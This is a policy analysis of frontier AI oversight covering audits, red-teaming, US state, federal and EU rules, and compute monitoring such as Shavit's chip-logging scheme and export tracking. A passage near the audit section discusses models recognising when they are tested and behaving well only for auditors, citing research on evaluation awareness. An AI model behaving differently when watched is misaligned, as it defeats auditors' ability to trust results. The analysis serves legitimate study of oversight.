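*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how third-party audits could work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, published it as he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. Brundage and his colleagues nonetheless acknowledge that auditing as they define it does not yet exist.

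Outside testers have mostly examined AI models, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes safety decisions. A model can do harm before its release if somebody steals it or the company uses it carelessly internally. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They checked these categories against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, and every incident fit except those that did not involve frontier AI or had not done very significant harm.

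The auditor then needs access. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but that reveals little about how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 still had only an ordinary user's access. A few, mainly government institutes, had seen models' chains of reasoning or internal documents. A full audit could also require interviews with staff, records of how the company uses its computing power, and a look at the model's internal workings. Companies have trade secrets, so some of this would have to happen on their premises under confidentiality agreements, as in a financial audit.

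Testing has advanced considerably since 2023. Evaluators now have tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or a tendency to deceive, but the results are hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that rewording a test question can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably no help in making a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. If Righetti is right, such tests are good at identifying weak models that pose little risk, but become less informative as models improve. He suggests more realistic tests, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts can make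 a weapon with a model's help, presumably using a harmless substitute.

The pass mark is the least developed part. In 2023 there was no agreed level of danger at which a model should fail, and there still isn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function", as Scholefield and colleagues report. Most leading developers now have safety policies that set out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and an auditor can check whether a company has kept to its own policy. This is much easier than judging whether the model is safe, but a company that promised little would pass easily.

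An audit report should state how much of the evidence the auditor accepted without verifying it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident a reader can be in the findings, not how safe the model is. At level 1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At level 2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

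According to the paper, the best current practice reaches level 1, the lowest on its scale. One of its examples is a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, but they did not rate its work highly.

Under FLI's proposal, a company that failed its audit could not release the system. A single check before release would not have been enough, however, because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

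### The accountability consultation and its report

In its April 2023 consultation, the Commerce Department's NTIA asked, among other things, which evaluations a company should do before and after deployment, what would make a certificate meaningful, which other industries offered useful examples, and whether the government should require audits or licenses.

NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). According to the report, private individuals sent about 1,250 of the more than 1,440 comments. Of the roughly 175 sent by or on behalf of organizations, 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from academic and research bodies.

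The organizations disagreed about compulsory audits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, wanted outside audits of both the model and its developer, before and after release. The software association BSA preferred that companies assess high-risk systems themselves. TechNet, another industry association, thought it was too early to require independent audits, and the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, opposed uniform requirements for them. OpenAI supported licenses for the most capable future models but thought voluntary commitments were enough for testing before release.

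Goodman supported making some audits compulsory. She accepted that companies' own assessments were more mature than outside ones, but argued that they would probably not be enough because a company may judge itself too leniently. She said an audit should cover whether the system does what its developer claims, whether its risks are acceptable, the quality of its data, the company's internal controls, and what the company tells the public. In her view, auditors need information from the company, and their findings achieve little unless regulation, liability or customers then penalize a bad result.

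The sixth of the report's eight recommendations, as summarized by NTIA (2024), is that federal agencies should require independent audits and inspections of high-risk models and systems, in some cases both before and after release. The recommendation is more cautious in the full text, where agencies should require evaluations "as needed", under existing powers or new ones from Congress, and certification is only one option. Goodman considered it impractical to certify every AI system and warned that mandatory certification before release could protect established companies from new competitors.

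The recommendation is close to FLI's, but there is little sign that it came from FLI. Goodman's footnote on support for reviewing powerful models before release cites OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and the French nonprofit SaferAI, among others, but not FLI. However, FLI had listed Goodman in September 2023 among the auditing experts it wanted governments to consult.

The policy analyst Hodan Omaar objected to the NTIA report in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), arguing that the government should encourage companies to hire AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they are easier to adapt. That is an advantage when the technology changes every few months, though companies can also adapt voluntary frameworks to serve their own interests. The NTIA report was not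 binding, and the administration that had commissioned it left office ten months later.

### Red-teaming as a substitute

Companies came closest to accepting outside audits in 2023 with the first of their voluntary commitments to the White House, which promised internal and external red-teaming of major new models, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. The list overlaps heavily with the dangers FLI wanted auditors to test for. The companies also agreed to a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, where, as Goodman notes, thousands of people tried to find faults in AI systems.

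Red-teaming differs from certification, even when outsiders do it. A red team looks for ways to make a model misbehave. It can prove that a fault exists, but finding none doesn't prove the model is safe, because the team may have been unlucky, unskilled or short of time. A certifier has to reach a conclusion about the whole system, and so needs a standard to judge it against.

The commitments also let the company pick the testers and set their deadline. Goodman warns that it may also make them sign nondisclosure agreements that limit what they can tell the public. If the testers found something alarming, the company alone decided whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead. FLI's proposal would have taken that decision away from the company. Red-teaming can still make models safer, as it did before GPT-4's release, but it gives outsiders little assurance when a developer wants to cut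 corners.

### State, federal and European rules in December 2026

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to show the state's attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without an audit requirement. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use outside assessors, and to disclose how much, if at all, those assessors were involved in testing each new model.

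New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislators initially approved an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither state requires developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance.

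The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. It applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and took in over $500 million in the previous year. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the bill. Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, though the company can make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. They must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, describe any important departures, and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

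This is the closest any American law has come to FLI's first recommendation, but its auditors check whether a company is following its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the company sets its own danger thresholds. It has to address only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not have to cover discrimination in lending, FLI's first example of harm. A bad report does not block a release, though the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of that revenue.

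Illinois officials will also see less than California officials would have seen under SB 1047. DLA Piper notes that Illinois officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report, so a company could black out the passages regulators most need if it can justify the redactions.

Members of Congress have also drafted audit rules. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and supervise private auditors for developers of large frontier models. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". Neither would be binding unless Congress passed it. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules include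 audits at least as strict.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but the Act lets them do so themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply also promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models, and it can tell them to withdraw a model.

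Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. The Code partly supports that reading for general-purpose models. But Fortune wrongly described the assessment of systems for loans or social benefits as external. Most companies selling such systems may assess them on their own, as they could under the 2021 draft.

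| Scheme | Outside examination | Standard | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's proposal, 2023 | Accredited auditor, before release | Appropriate safeguards, remaining risks disclosed | No release |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Red team that the company picks, before release | None | The company decides |
| California and New York | None required | The company's published framework | Fines |
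| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent auditor, every year | The law and the company's framework | Fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company's own risk limits, open to challenge by the Commission | Fines or withdrawal |

### Arguments about whether audits would work

Many companies told NTIA that it was too early to require audits because nobody had agreed on what auditors should measure. Goodman partly accepted this and wanted the government to help develop standards first. The lack of standards is a serious problem for FLI's certificate, which auditors could not have granted or refused consistently in 2023, but it matters less when auditors only check a company's claims. If a developer states that it tested a model for help with bioweapons and encrypted the model's parameters, an auditor can check this without deciding how safe a model must be. Illinois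 has in effect chosen this easier kind of audit. Repeated audits may also help produce the missing standards, since auditors who work with several companies can compare their methods.

Payment is a harder problem to solve, because the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who therefore has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditing has well-known failures of this kind, and Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Illinois law bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The law also does not create a system for accrediting auditors, which FLI had asked for, and requires only that they have demonstrated competence.

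Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. A regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, which would remove most of the incentive to please the client. Charitable funding does not fully remove conflicts of interest. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies and a firm that insures AI risks.

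Audit costs would have been a bigger problem under FLI's proposal than under the laws that followed. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of annual revenue for a start-up earning $2 million, but only 0.06% for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. FLI's proposal covered every general-purpose model and had no exemption for small companies, so it could well have driven some out of the market. A revenue threshold mostly solves this problem, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

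There may not be enough competent auditors to audit even the largest developers. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI told NTIA that only a few people and organizations could audit the most advanced models. Many people with the right skills work at the AI companies, which can pay more. A legal requirement would attract more people to the profession, and the delay until 2028 gives Illinois some time. But a rush of new auditors could lower the quality of the work.

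The most worrying objection to audits is that a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well for the auditor and differently afterwards. This objection hardly figured in the 2023 debate. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the likelier test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models have become far more capable since then, so the 83% figure probably understates the problem today.

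A good test result is harder to trust when a model can recognize the test, because an auditor cannot tell whether the model would behave as well unobserved. This does not prove that the model will cheat. More realistic tests help only until models learn to recognize those too. Auditors can instead study records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, look for signs of concealment in its internal workings, or check whether the company's safeguards would hold if the model did misbehave. All of these require deep access to the company, which few outside evaluators have. FLI's certificate would have rested largely on test scores. Test awareness is a strong reason against that approach, and a reason to give auditors more access than they have now.

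## Oversight of computing power

In the second recommendation of its April 2023 paper, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted governments to control the computing power needed to train a model, so that they could step in before there was a model to audit. A developer would get large amounts of specialized compute only after completing a "comprehensive risk assessment", with a detailed plan for reducing the risks to individuals, communities and society. The assessment would also have to consider risks that arise later, when other companies build on the model.

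Governments would monitor how data centers in their countries used computing power. Large hardware suppliers and cloud companies would carry out know-your-customer checks. Chips would also contain firmware (low-level software that runs the hardware) that could alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs.

FLI left open how strict the rule would be. It did not specify how much compute counted as large or who would review the assessments. Read literally, the recommendation required a developer only to complete an assessment, so a laboratory that recorded a grave risk would still have received its chips. But FLI also wrote of "unauthorized" training runs, which implies that someone could refuse authorization, so the recommendation is best read as a call for permits.

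The only American rules on AI chips at the time were the October 2022 export controls, and FLI pointed out two gaps in them. Officials could not detect a company gathering chips for a very large training run inside the United States, because only exports to certain countries needed a license. Chinese companies were also getting around the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

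### Why start with chips

FLI argued that compute is easier to monitor and govern than talent, data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm in minutes, and nobody can take it back after a leak. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and the thousands of chips behind a model like GPT-4 need a building, electricity and cooling. Officials can also measure compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, but the quality of an algorithm has no comparable unit.

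The supply chain is also narrow. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments would have had few sites to monitor. FLI cited an earlier, detailed proposal for government monitoring of compute, which the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several Anthropic employees had drafted in August 2022.

The drawback of overseeing computing power is that the same chips also serve harmless purposes. From outside, a data center training a dangerous model looks just like one training a useful model. To tell them apart, an inspector has to find out what the chips computed, which companies regard as a trade secret.

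### Shavit's monitoring scheme

As a solution, FLI pointed to a design by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, uses nuclear inspections as a precedent. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, yet international inspectors have checked for decades that countries use them as promised.

His scheme starts on the chips used for training, each of which holds some of the model's parameters in its memory. These parameters change at every training step. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and save a copy of the parameters it holds. The timing would be random because an owner who knew it in advance could swap in harmless parameters just before each copy was made. The owner would keep the copy. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that matches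 only that copy and does not reveal its contents, and store the hash where the owner could not alter it.

An inspector who finds a hash then asks the owner which training run produced it. The owner must have kept a transcript of the run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector would repeat a few short stretches and check that each one, started from one saved version, ends close to the next. An exact match can't be expected because tiny hardware differences make even identical runs diverge.

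All this is useless if the owner has a secret stock of chips, so governments would register every chip at the factory and update the register whenever someone resold one. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security features, but expects most such attacks to leave damage an inspector could see.

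Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If each chip they pick has a probability q of carrying evidence, the number they must inspect to catch the run with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose a company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips secretly spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's estimated total, over a year. The run would occupy about 314 chips at full speed, or 0.31% of the company's stock. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of them will have saved at least one in any 30-day period, so q is about 0.30% of all the company's chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips over the year, less than 1% of the stock, to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

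Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. Inspectors would need to examine about 24,000 of the 100,000 chips each year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, but only 60 to catch one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. By the same formula, about 23 inspectors would be enough for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. These estimates apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit doesn't show that the run broke it.

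In 2023, nobody had a method that could reliably tell a genuine training transcript from a carefully faked one, and researchers had already found ways to fool the existing checks. One of Shavit's more promising ideas was to make developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, but he could not see how to apply it to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts generate much of the data. This gap matters more now because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

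Chips also can't easily distinguish training a neural network from simulating the climate. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit wrote, owners would have to exempt some of their chips from logging. The same problem undermines FLI's version, because FLI wanted firmware that could recognize an unauthorized run and raise the alarm. That went beyond Shavit's design, FLI's own source, in which the firmware saves evidence for an inspector to interpret later.

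Chipmakers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit presented the scheme as a design with a list of unsolved problems that he hoped others would work on.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used no special firmware. It relied on companies to report on themselves. In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports within 90 days from any company that was developing a sufficiently large model or showed an intention to do so. Each company had to keep the government informed about

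- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the company's report had to cover any tests of whether the model made it easier to develop biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

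Biden set provisional thresholds and told the department to update them regularly. A model met the threshold if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster met it if its machines were in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. By Shavit's figure for the H100 chip, reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s.

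The two main thresholds fit together. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a cluster never reaches its theoretical speed. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations a second and running at 40% of its rating would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The same cluster would match GPT-4's estimated training compute, about a fifth of the threshold, in six days. Biden therefore meant the threshold to cover the next generation of models rather than existing ones. He set a much lower threshold for biological models, equal to a third of GPT-3's training compute, which the cluster would pass in 42 minutes.

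FLI had wanted companies to need permission to train models, but Biden's order only required them to report to the government. A company could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, describe its safeguards, and continue training. The order was limited to reporting partly because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. A training permit would probably have needed a new statute.

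Reports still have some value. Officials who know of a training run months ahead can ask questions, prepare defenses or go to Congress, and a company that must hand over its test results has a stronger reason to run the tests well. But these benefits depend on officials reading the reports and having the power to respond, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run.

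Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have to verify their customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Biden relied on emergency economic powers for these rules. In a message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he justified them by citing a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

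These were know-your-customer checks of the kind FLI had asked for, but they applied only to foreign customers. Under the provisional definition, a cloud company had to report a training run only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have finished the same training in 58 days on a cluster half that size without triggering a report.

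FLI deserves only modest credit for section 4.2. The duty to report clusters comes closest to FLI's March letter, which had called for tracking "large pools" of computing power, but the proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Anthropic employees was older. The cloud rules built on an order about foreign cloud customers that Donald Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Tegmark asked the Senate for a register of large hardware purchases and training runs only six days before Biden signed the order.

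### The draft rules of 2024 and the revocation

The Commerce Department turned Biden's instructions into two draft regulations. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. In September it proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of computing clusters above the capacity threshold, file quarterly reports that include their plans for the next six months. It had not finalized either regulation when Biden left office.

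When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the draft rule on developers' reports. The identity checks for foreign cloud customers had a firmer basis because they rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which he did not revoke, but the duty to report AI training had come from Biden's order.

Section 4.2 is hard to judge because no company is known to have released a model above its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP while the order was in force. Epoch estimates that the first model released above the threshold was Grok-3, which came out a month after the order was revoked. The duty to report also covered planned and current training, so it could have applied to Grok-3 and other models before their release.

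### Thresholds in state and European law

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model using the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total as well as the first stage of training, and applies most of its duties only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

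New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it also covered distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, and required a model's training compute to have cost at least $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Removing the cost test simplified the law, but without the distillation provision it can miss models that acquire many of a larger model's abilities with far less compute.

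The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times lower, so even GPT-4 would exceed it by Epoch's estimate. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk and change the threshold itself, so the European rule is easier to correct than a threshold written into a state law.

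| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
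| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor from 2028 | Takes effect in 2027 |

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before they start training. New York comes closest to having a public register of developers. It opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register. But they only have to register as companies, not register each training run.

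*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a group of policy researchers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related case for California's law. It argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and that making companies disclose evidence now lets legislators write better rules later. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it is a weaker answer to FLI's fear of a single irreversible accident, because the evidence would then come too late.

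Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that nobody regulates the development of frontier models at the federal level. The state laws may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also create a federal definition of a frontier model.

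### Tracking exported chips

The US government has been much more willing to control chips that leave the country. The 2022 export controls remained in place after the change of president, though with some looser limits. As of early December 2026, the government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, while a proposed ban would cover the newer Blackwell chips.

Smuggling has been the main weakness of the export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that investigators must follow a shipment through many companies and countries, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has very few people to do it. In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of AI chips to be able to verify where the chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker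 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself.

The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could thus confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer unless someone has copied the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

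In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. A demonstration of the timing method on H100 chips, reported in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), also suggests that tracking is feasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. It also complains that trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before it can be required, when the only way to get that proof is to deploy it.

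The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders had already agreed. The second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

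Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Nvidia has also started to act on its own, announcing on 30 November that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for American government audits.

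These bills would close part of the gap that FLI described in 2023. The rule on remote access addresses FLI's complaint that Chinese companies could rent the computing power they were not allowed to buy. But a location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, and the bill covers only exports. An American company could still train any model on a million chips in the United States without federal approval.

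### Whether a fixed threshold still works

A limit on training compute is a proxy for a limit on dangerous abilities, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute. By Epoch's estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which outscores GPT-4o, took less than a tenth of the American compute threshold to train and 3% less than the European one, though the estimate's likely error is much larger than 3%. Low training compute does not guarantee safety either. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American government testers found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models, which SB 53 would not cover, were far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

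A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the price of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, many more companies could afford to train models above the threshold, though such models would by then be unremarkable. The states' revenue test limits this problem, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models from most of the rules.

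In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Epoch also estimates that xAI has passed this threshold, but it puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at about two-thirds of it. Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether even OpenAI's best-known model of 2025 counts as a frontier model under California law. Epoch projects that about 30 models will have passed the threshold by the start of 2027.

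Compute that a model uses after its initial training is harder to regulate. California counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but not compute used to answer questions. Biden's requirement to report large computing clusters, which no state adopted, would have stayed useful longer because it applied to clusters built for training regardless of how their owners later used them.

FLI had already written in 2023 that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed, but that the most powerful systems would probably remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. Shavit made the same point in defense of his scheme. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs, and society most needs time to prepare for these abilities.

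This is a good reply if the purpose is early warning. Suppose a model that could guide a novice through making a bioweapon first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and two years later takes 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would alert officials to the first such model, giving them two years to prepare for those that need less computing power. If the purpose is to prevent such models from being built, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. SB 53 at least requires California's technology department to report every year from 2027 on whether the definition still fits.

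A better design would use compute as a first filter. Regulators could use the amount of compute planned for a training run to decide who must report or undergo an assessment before training begins, and then test the finished model to decide what further rules apply. The European rule works somewhat like this, because developers above the threshold can argue that their models are harmless, and the Commission can extend the rule to dangerous models below it.

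### Privacy and trade secrets

A government that monitors training can learn about a company's methods, data and research direction, and it may leak what it learns. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department would have held information of interest to foreign intelligence services, including the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and a description of how each company guarded its models.

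Shavit tried to design a scheme that avoids this problem. The company at first gives the inspector only hashes. It reveals the transcripts only inside a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster runs the tests, and the inspector learns whether the company followed the rules but doesn't see its data or its model. If the company doesn't want inspectors in its buildings, it can send the selected chips to a neutral site. The scheme would protect secrets better than ordinary reports do, but it depends on the same unfinished methods for checking transcripts, and the two sides would have to build and maintain computers that both trust.

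The chip-location bill would require much less information, since knowing which country a chip is in reveals little about its owner's research. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed more intrusive monitoring until after a feasibility study.

Privacy becomes a bigger problem if governments lower the threshold to keep up with better methods. In Shavit's example of a company with 100,000 chips, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 13 times as many inspections as catching one of 1.3 × 10²⁶. A lower threshold also brings in universities and small companies that have never trained anything near the frontier. Shavit limited his proposal to specialized chips in data centers. Enforcing rules on small models as well would require governments to police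 what people do on their own computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable.

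## A national AI agency and licenses for powerful models

Somebody has to set a compute threshold, lower it as methods improve and act when a developer crosses it. In its third recommendation of April 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for every country to have an AI agency that could do this. It expected such an agency to concentrate expertise and make a patchwork of rules less likely. Britain already had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, the EU was legislating for an AI Board, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu had announced a bill for a commission that might lead to an American agency. FLI wanted governments to set up their agencies quickly and eventually coordinate them through an international body.

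### Korinek's AI Control Council

FLI took the agency's design from *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Brookings in December 2021, in which the economist Anton Korinek proposed an "AI Control Council". He wrote it shortly after the whistleblower Frances Haugen exposed internal research at Facebook. According to Haugen, the company knew that Instagram was associated with worse body-image problems among teenage girls but put user engagement first.

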